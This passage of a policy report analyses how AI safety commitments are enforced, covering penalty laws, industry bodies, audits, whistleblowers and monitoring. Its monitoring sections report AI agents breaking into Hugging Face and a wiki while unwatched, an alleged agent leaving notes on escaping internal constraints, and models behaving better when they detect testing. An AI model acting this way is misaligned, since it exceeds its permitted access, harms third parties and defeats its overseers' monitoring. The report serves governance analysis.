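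The researchers then varied whether the students could talk and whether they could pay a fee to fine one another. The table gives results for groups in which each student had 25 tokens a round, as percentages of the most the group could have gained from the shared resource.

| Condition | Share of possible gain | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
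| One discussion, no fines | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion, no fines | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

Talking helped a lot even though nobody could enforce what the group agreed. This is encouraging for voluntary commitments, particularly if the companies keep meeting. But groups that agreed on a plan and chose to have fines did best, and their members broke the agreement in only 4% of decisions. Groups that could have chosen fines but rejected them gained 56% of what was possible, and their members broke agreements 42% of the time.

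Students who fined one another without any discussion spent so much on punishment, sometimes in revenge, that they ended up worse off than groups with no fines. A regulator that imposes penalties before anyone has agreed what counts as a breach might get a similar result.

The comparison between groups that chose fines and groups that rejected them is less reliable than the other findings, because there were only a few such groups and the more cooperative ones may have been more willing to accept fines. The students could also see what everyone had invested after each round, whereas AI developers can't see one another's testing in this way. The experiments therefore show how well sanctions can work when monitoring is easier than it is under any of the AI arrangements.

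### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

The American chemical industry provides a test outside the laboratory. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell sharply. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. Members had to commit to it from 1989, but the association did not expel companies that fell short.

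Andrew King and Michael Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for roughly 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than comparable companies when they joined. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members.

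King and Lenox suggest that poor performers could join to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so members might have improved even more slowly without it. But the result casts doubt on the hope that shared norms and peer pressure would be enough.

A later study was more favourable to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) examined 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership reduced accidents by about two thirds. In separate work, they had found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the programme. The difference fits the deterrence condition. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, so *L* is large even if nobody imposes a penalty, while the harm from legal emissions falls mostly on other people.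 By the same reasoning, a voluntary AI commitment should work better against a failure that would immediately embarrass the developer than against a harm that nobody can trace to a particular model.

American nuclear operators built a system with stronger incentives. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect and grade each plant. The institute discusses the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, and the operators' mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

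The institute could also bypass a chief executive and go to the company's board. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute had been warning the plant's owner for years, and early in 1988 it sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of management. The company's two top executives soon left.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply after 1980. The institute does not deserve all the credit, because federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island. The regulator's power to close plants also made it risky for them to ignore the institute's criticism. The case therefore supports peer review backed by state power more than peer review alone.

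Nuclear operators also had two reasons to police one another that AI developers mostly lack. Many were regional monopolies, so helping a weak plant did not help a competitor. And if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, federal law requires every operator to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Private nuclear insurers provide only $500 million for a site, according to Thomas, which is less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft. If one AI developer caused a catastrophe, all developers would probably face stricter rules, but its rivals would not have to pay for the damage.

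### Fines in force and on the way

Lawmakers have begun to attach penalties to promises that companies first made voluntarily. CSIS compared nine texts, some binding and some voluntary, and found the same four duties in each: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. For a developer that had already promised these things, the main change in the statutes is the "or else", meaning the penalty for a breach.

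| Law | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

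California's penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident, or do not follow their own framework. Smaller developers have some of the same reporting duties but do not face this fine. According to a California State Assembly analysis (2025), legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. When Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter Senate Bill 1047 a year earlier, he wrote that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable" (quoted in another California State Assembly analysis). The consequences in Senate Bill 53 are clear enough, but not very severe for a company with billions in revenue. In the invented example above, even the original $10 million maximum would not have deterred an early release.

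Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also puts more legal risk on developers that make more ambitious commitments. A developer that promises outside testing of every model can be fined for skipping one, but a promise to consider outside testing "where appropriate" is hard to break. A minimum standard that applies to every developer would remove much of the advantage of making vague promises.

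In Europe, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties under the AI Act, withholding information, or refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

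The EU also rewards cooperation. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way. These benefits discourage breaches only if signers can lose them, since otherwise a company could sign, ignore the code and still benefit.

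All these laws let the enforcer decide whether to act, just as the judge in the Snatch Game may punish theft but does not have to. If an attorney general rarely sues, companies have to guess at *p*. Larger penalties can partly make up for weaker enforcement, and vice versa, but the American states have set fines too small for this to do much to deter a profitable release.

### The bills before Congress

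Three federal bills in December 2026 would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the most detailed penalties. The table lists those in the July 2026 version. The two larger amounts are maximums set out in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The $10,000 is a fixed sum in the bill text, which her office also published.

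| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Large developer has no current registration, files false information or pays its fee late | $10,000 a day |
| Breach of duties on transparency, reporting or outside verification | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Defying an emergency order about a model | Up to $10 million per violation per day; a crime if wilful |

Daily fines address a weakness of the state laws, under which a developer could pay once and continue the violation. The emergency order may cost a developer more than any fine. It could suspend a model for up to 90 days, and the commerce secretary could renew it on a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the model earned $100 million a month, a 90-day suspension would cost its developer about $300 million.

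The bill also widens the group of possible enforcers. Under the Office of Rep. Trahan's July text, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could sue over breaches of the verification rules and ask a court to order compliance. If each of five attorneys general had an independent 30% chance of suing over a given breach, at least one would sue 83% of the time. But their decisions would be linked, since they would see the same evidence and a federal case would halt the states' cases on the same violations. Even so, a developer could not count on avoiding a suit just by being on good terms with one administration.

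Outside verifiers would face lighter liability. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety measures, but a person harmed in a catastrophe could sue that verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade cautious firms to enter a new and risky business. But a verifier paid by the developer would also face little legal risk from a careless report, so careful verification would depend mainly on the government's power to license verifiers.

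The July version would have prevented states from adding their own duties on the same subjects. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws but contains no binding federal safety standards. A developer could therefore face heavy fines for failing to report or submit to verification, yet still have much freedom to decide how safe its models must be.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before an advanced model goes on sale. A licence changes the developer's incentives because the developer has to satisfy the government before it earns anything from the model. An unapproved public release would be easy to detect, but secret use inside the company would not.

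The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announces civil penalties but gives no amounts. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Unlike a fixed fine, this liability would rise with the harm, up to the limit of what the company can pay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law.

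In its June blueprint, OpenAI calls for "enforceable consequences" when companies fail in their duties and opposes blanket protection from liability. It would also require a government evaluation before the most capable models go on sale, but the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could release "without penalty" if the evaluation ran late. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that the requirement would then bind developers only to the extent that the government had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Khan also notes that the blueprint reduces liability, which would give its other duties force, to a single principle. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

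### A supervised industry body

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, proposes a middle way between company promises and direct regulation. Congress would require every leading AI developer to join a self-regulatory body, supervised by a government agency, that writes binding rules and punishes breaches. Thomas bases the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American securities firms. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, and it can fine firms, suspend them or bar them from the business. Firms can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to the courts.

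For AI, Thomas would give this role to the Frontier Model Forum. If a model scored above a threshold on a biological risk test, the developer would have to complete further tests before release. A developer that released the model without them could be fined or have the model suspended, and the agency could sue if the forum did nothing. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and small rule changes could take effect immediately.

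The proposal does well on two terms of the deterrence condition. Suspension is a large penalty, and a body whose staff know the technology and earn market salaries would be more likely to recognise a breach than an underfunded agency. Compulsory membership would also prevent companies from leaving when a rule became inconvenient, though Responsible Care's weakest performers had no need to leave.

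Common rules would only partly end the race in which careful companies fall behind, although Thomas argues that they would end it. Each company would lose less by complying, because its rivals would have to wait too. But a company could still gain by cheating, and could gain even more than before, since it would have the market to itself if it released early while all the others waited. The body would therefore need strong penalties and good monitoring from the start.

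Its small membership is a more serious problem. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. Each would be easier to watch than firms in finance, where Bernie Madoff's fraud went unnoticed among thousands. But companies that repeatedly judge one another have a reason to be lenient and an opportunity to hold back a rival. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. The industry's own regulatory body had not stopped the practice, which profited many of its members, and the SEC later required more outsiders on that body's board. AI developers similarly share an interest in cheap tests and short delays, so independent directors would need a majority of the board seats.

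The heaviest penalty may also be slow to take effect. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power unsupervised. Thomas would give the supervising agency the final say, which should meet the court's concern. But if the agency had to review a suspension before it took effect, people could keep using a dangerous model in the meantime. A suspension would also do nothing about copies of a model whose weights the developer had already published.

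## Where monitoring fails

An industry body with the power to suspend a model would still have to find out that a developer had broken a rule. In the deterrence condition, *p* is the chance that someone detects a breach and imposes the penalty, which takes several steps. Somebody must have the job of monitoring, get access to the developer's models and records, measure what is happening, decide whether the developer broke a rule, and be free to report the finding. Somebody else must then act on the report.

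The table matches these steps to Ostrom's rule types. The matching is an interpretation and comes from no published study.

| Link | What the rules must settle | Main rule types |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Who has the job of watching, and who qualifies for it | Position, boundary |
| Access | What the developer must let the monitor see | Choice, information |
| Measurement | What the monitor must test or record, and which outcomes to look for | Choice, scope |
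| Verdict | Whose judgement decides whether there was a breach | Aggregation |
| Report | Whom the monitor may or must tell | Information |
| Consequence | Who must act on the report, and what the breach costs | Choice, payoff |

Suppose each of the six links holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then works only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If one link holds just 20% of the time, the chain works only 12% of the time. Making the other five links perfect would raise this only to 20%, while raising the weak link to 90% would restore it to 53%. In the earlier invented example of an early release, a fine of $10 million a day deterred the developer only if the chance of detection was above 27%, so one link this weak would be enough to stop the fine from deterring it.

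### Whom the monitor answers to

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom reported who did the monitoring in irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities had managed successfully for generations. The monitors either used the resource themselves or answered to those who did. In some irrigation systems, monitoring takes little extra effort. Where farmers take water in turns, the farmer who is waiting has good reason to make sure the neighbour's turn ends on time, and the neighbour, still at the channel, can see whether the next turn starts early. Users who hire a guard instead can dismiss one who sleeps on the job.

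Few monitors of AI developers answer to the people a dangerous model would harm. A developer's safety staff answer to its management. A private evaluator needs the developer's invitation, and the American testing centre's officials now reportedly answer to the White House. California's attorney general comes closest to Ostrom's pattern, because the state's voters elect them. Ostrom was describing what long-lived arrangements had in common, so a monitor who answers to the people at risk can still fail for other reasons.

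### Role, access and measurement

When companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, the government created no mechanism to monitor them or to tell the public about progress. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* calls this a key design flaw. A company can also abolish a monitoring role it already has. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. The other groups may do the work just as well, but responsibility is harder to trace when several teams share it.

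Access was the main limit on the outside investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research had six days inside the company, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They still produced a 91-page analysis, so even brief access can be useful, but they had no mandate to look for warning signs that OpenAI might have missed in June.

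A group of state attorneys general believed there had been such signs. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) describes an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. It also mentions earlier tests with disconnected monitoring systems. These details are allegations, since the attorneys general were quoting other people's accounts, some from unnamed insiders.

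The letter also raises a measurement problem. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Automated monitors help, but rare events are difficult for them too. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and misbehave seriously in ten. A monitor that catches 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which nine are real. Staff who check 500 of these alarms a day at random will find roughly one serious case every two days, out of the twenty that occur in that time. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they would in ordinary use, so a good result may be misleading.

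### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even with good data, people may disagree about whether a developer broke a rule. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about a month after California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the state law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides.

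OpenAI had activated the safeguards it associates with High cybersecurity capability for GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over additional safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these for any model at the High level in cybersecurity, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in testing and that the company's internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

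Whether there was a breach depends on what the framework means and what the model could do. The table assumes that OpenAI left out the additional safeguards.

| Reading of the framework | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity capability alone triggers the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| The model must also have long-range autonomy | No breach | Breach |

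OpenAI complied only if it was right on both points. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. But the clarification came out with the release it justified, so it could not guide anyone beforehand. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

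OpenAI's factual claim is also difficult to check. The company has said it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relies on proxies, which are tests of something related. The Midas Project argued that these proxies could not prove the model lacked the ability, since OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason for caution. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, it wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but it applied the associated safeguards anyway. However, it did not apply the additional safeguards as a precaution in case the model was autonomous. This may have been reasonable if the proxy results were far below any worrying level, but a framework that specified how to treat inconclusive evidence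 would be much easier to enforce.

The Midas Project cannot settle the dispute, because the law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, Rob Bonta. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the allegation appears to have followed. At the start of October, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in a wider investigation of security incidents and risks involving its models, but Nolan does not connect the subpoena with GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation remains unproven, and nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the company complied.

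Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly. But the unclear wording of OpenAI's plan made it hard to tell whether the company had complied.

### What staff may tell an evaluator

A monitor's findings are of little use if they stay inside the company. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but did not disclose it until independent researchers did. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents. It has also conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

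In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter to the company's safety leadership on 8 October, and OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals the next day. The dispute is partly about what an employee may say to METR.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the reasons the three fired employees say they were given. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and in his view, talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

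Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, says OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter states that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

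Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. The three call these reasons pretexts and believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

OpenAI says that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include continued work with outside evaluators. Nolan notes that Bloomberg reported at least some of the information related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a real security interest, since such details could help an attacker.

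EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of 22 October that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the encrypted app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

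The public evidence does not show which side is right. OpenAI has not described the information or the conduct in question, and METR declined to comment. Disappearing messages could conceal either a leak or an innocent conversation. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors.

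The dismissals could weaken monitoring whatever OpenAI's motive was. An evaluator with limited time depends on employees who know which records exist and which results looked odd. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Employees who cannot tell which conversations are safe will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without revealing secrets by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases.

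### After the report

In a separate project, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. METR reported vulnerabilities in the historical system it examined. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI told METR it had patched those affecting the system in use, but METR said it had not evaluated that claim.

In this case METR, an outside group, had the role and the access, found vulnerabilities and reported them. But no published rule required OpenAI to fix them by a set date or to let METR test the fixes. OpenAI may well have fixed them all. METR could have checked this with a short second test, because it already knew from the first where to look.

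### Scoring companies from outside

Researchers without access can still score companies on what they publish. The most recent broad attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The table compares it with two studies from 2025.

| Source | What it scores | Method | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Sixteen companies' conduct against their promises | Scoring rubric and public information | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
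| Stelling and colleagues | Twelve companies' safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in older industries | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% are not comparable. OpenAI's score measures how well it kept the White House promises, which were often vague, so a company could earn marks with fairly modest steps. Anthropic's score comes from Stelling and colleagues, who compared frameworks with the standards of fields such as aviation. The median framework in their study scored 18%. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%, three times the median.

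For the *AI Safety Index*, researchers gathered public material up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. The seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. One area covers safety frameworks, under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues used: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
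|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai), two of the Seoul signers missing from METR's December 2025 list, still had not published a full framework by June 2026.

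The grades are less precise than they look. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all lacked a published framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Yet DeepSeek received an F on frameworks and the other two a D-. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts agreed.

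The timing of the index also shows how little published documents can reveal about daily practice, including whether anyone monitors tests as they run. The experts ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, with a C+, for the breadth of its testing and its work with outside testers. Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face while the company was not monitoring it.

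Some promises are also much easier to check than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Outsiders can look for a watermark, but companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The low security scores may therefore reflect both secrecy and neglect, and readers cannot tell from public documents how much each contributes.

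Public documents also can't show which tests a company decided not to run or what advice its leaders rejected. Most of the failures described above come from OpenAI, partly because it disclosed several incidents and let outsiders investigate. Other developers may have similar weaknesses that nobody has had the access to find.

### Audits, whistleblowers and an analysis body

OpenAI has asked California to amend Senate Bill 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would directly address the failure behind the Hugging Face breach. It would also impose on rivals a burden that OpenAI already bears. But developers would still monitor themselves, and outsiders would need a way to check that they do.

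Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An annual auditor could check whether a developer had fixed the previous year's faults, which METR did not get to do. The auditor could also ask the developer to clarify an ambiguous clause before a release depended on it.

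An annual audit is slow compared with the decisions it covers. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it, but an auditor might not examine such a decision until many months later. Auditors will probably also have to work from samples. If a developer made 200 safety decisions in a year and five broke its rules, an auditor who examined 20 at random would have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. The auditor would still have to recognise the breach, and someone would have to act on it.

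It is also unclear who will do the checks. ARI points out that no independent private market for them exists yet and that one will probably take time to develop. It wants the government to do the checks at first and gradually hand them over to government-approved private firms. ARI also objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework could therefore pass a company whose framework is weak.

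Whistleblowers can act sooner because they are already inside the company. But existing law protects California's whistleblowers from dismissal only if they disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, according to Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI, whom Nolan quotes. It does not cover disclosures to the press or private organisations such as METR. Bullock thinks it probably should not cover them, and he withheld judgement on OpenAI's dismissals until more facts were known.

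That limit makes sense because a company could hardly protect its secrets if staff could lawfully give them to any group they trusted. But unlike a newspaper, an evaluator can be invited in by the developer and bound by a confidentiality agreement. Lawmakers could protect employees who answer such an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope, while leaving other disclosures to outside groups unprotected. An employee in Korbak's position would then know in advance which conversations were protected.

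Legal protection also has to work in practice. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Even a well-protected employee can report only what someone has noticed. A whistleblower could have revealed that OpenAI was not monitoring a model, but not what the model did during that time.

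*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a different kind of body, a permanent research institution with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. It would study whether safety frameworks constrain companies, model how developers compete, and analyse incidents so that everyone could work from the same facts. Wallsten, the president of the Technology Policy Institute, drew inspiration from the RAND Corporation, whose researchers and their associates spent about fifteen years developing the concepts behind nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and second-strike capability.

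Much of the design is meant to protect the institution's independence. Wallsten notes that governments can repurpose their own bodies, as happened to the US AI Safety Institute, and that universities can close theirs, as Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Industry-funded groups, in his view, drift towards consensus. He therefore proposes a location away from political capitals and an irrevocable endowment, so that funders could not influence the research. The initial endowment would need to be about $300 million if the institution spent 4% of it each year.

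The institution would have no access to companies' models or training data. Wallsten argues that it would not need any, because its questions concern actors, incentives and institutions. It would also be free to criticise a developer, because it would not depend on that developer for access. But it would work largely from the same public documents as the studies that score companies from outside. METR and Redwood could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave them internal records, so Wallsten's scholars could not have done so by themselves.

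One objection Wallsten considers is that funders could simply enlarge existing institutions. METR already investigates incidents, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies. An endowed body could add continuity and independence to such work, but it might take a decade or more to develop its concepts. It would be better suited to judging, after several years, whether Illinois's audits had worked than to catching a breach before a release.

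## Who may change the rules

A monitor who checks a developer's conduct needs to know which version of the rules applied. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI published its reading of an ambiguous clause together with the model whose release depended on that reading. It could do so because it both writes and applies its framework.

### Amendment powers

The table codes the power to amend each arrangement. The coding is this report's own.

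| Arrangement | Who may amend it | Notice to outsiders | Does the old text bind until then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Publication by the effective date | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides; a board committee oversees | No set period | Yes, by implication |
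| Seoul commitments | No procedure for the joint text; each company may revise its own approach | The company publishes the change and its reasons | No rule |
| Network of safety institutes | The members together | No published rule | Little in it binds anyone |
| Testing agreements with the US centre | Both parties | Unpublished | Unknown |
| White House testing framework | The administration | None known | Outsiders cannot tell |
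| State laws | Legislature and governor | Public bills and votes | Yes |

Under Anthropic's own procedure, the board must consult the trust about a change but does not need its consent. The board could therefore delete the rule that the trust must approve risk reports that rely heavily on a marginal risk argument, even if the trust objected. The trust could respond later through the directors it elects, though perhaps not before a release.

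Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on" its effective date, so outsiders may get no warning. No clause keeps the old version in force for a model that staff are already assessing.

At OpenAI, a change to the framework follows the same process as a recommendation about safeguards, so the leaders who approve a release can also approve the rule it has to meet. It is less clear who would draft the change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the disbanding of the Preparedness team in July, but that OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI's denial casts doubt on the OECD's summary, which treats the team's end as settled.

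Governments have used their own amendment powers with little formality. The US Commerce Department renegotiated its first two testing agreements after a change of president, and the international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has kept a log of changes since the first version in September 2023, and the table lists the main ones. The third column is an interpretation. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of stricter safeguards.

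| Version | Change | Effect on the duty | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An early ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers ASL-3 for a model, only more testing | Weaker | The ability, at that level, did not call for ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far from a threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance | Different | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
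| 2.0 | A new threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research | Stronger | Rapid advances could outpace evaluation |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer has to define tests for the next safety level before it builds models at the current one | Weaker | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider | Weaker | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats did not depend on theft |
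| 3.0, February 2026 | The duty to pause without adequate safeguards gives way to duties that depend on rivals; Anthropic must publish risk reports | Weaker on halting, stronger on reporting | If one developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust may demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | Stronger | None in the log |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see the fully unredacted risk reports | Weaker | Some material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

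Version 2.0 followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had fallen short of its first policy in four ways. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced the specified autonomy tasks with others, and run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. In one domain, its tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk.

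The new text extended the three-month testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, so in both cases Anthropic changed the rule to fit its practice. Its reasons were plausible. Teams had been rushing tests to meet the deadline, and nobody could predict a model's abilities well enough to set a precise margin. But outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

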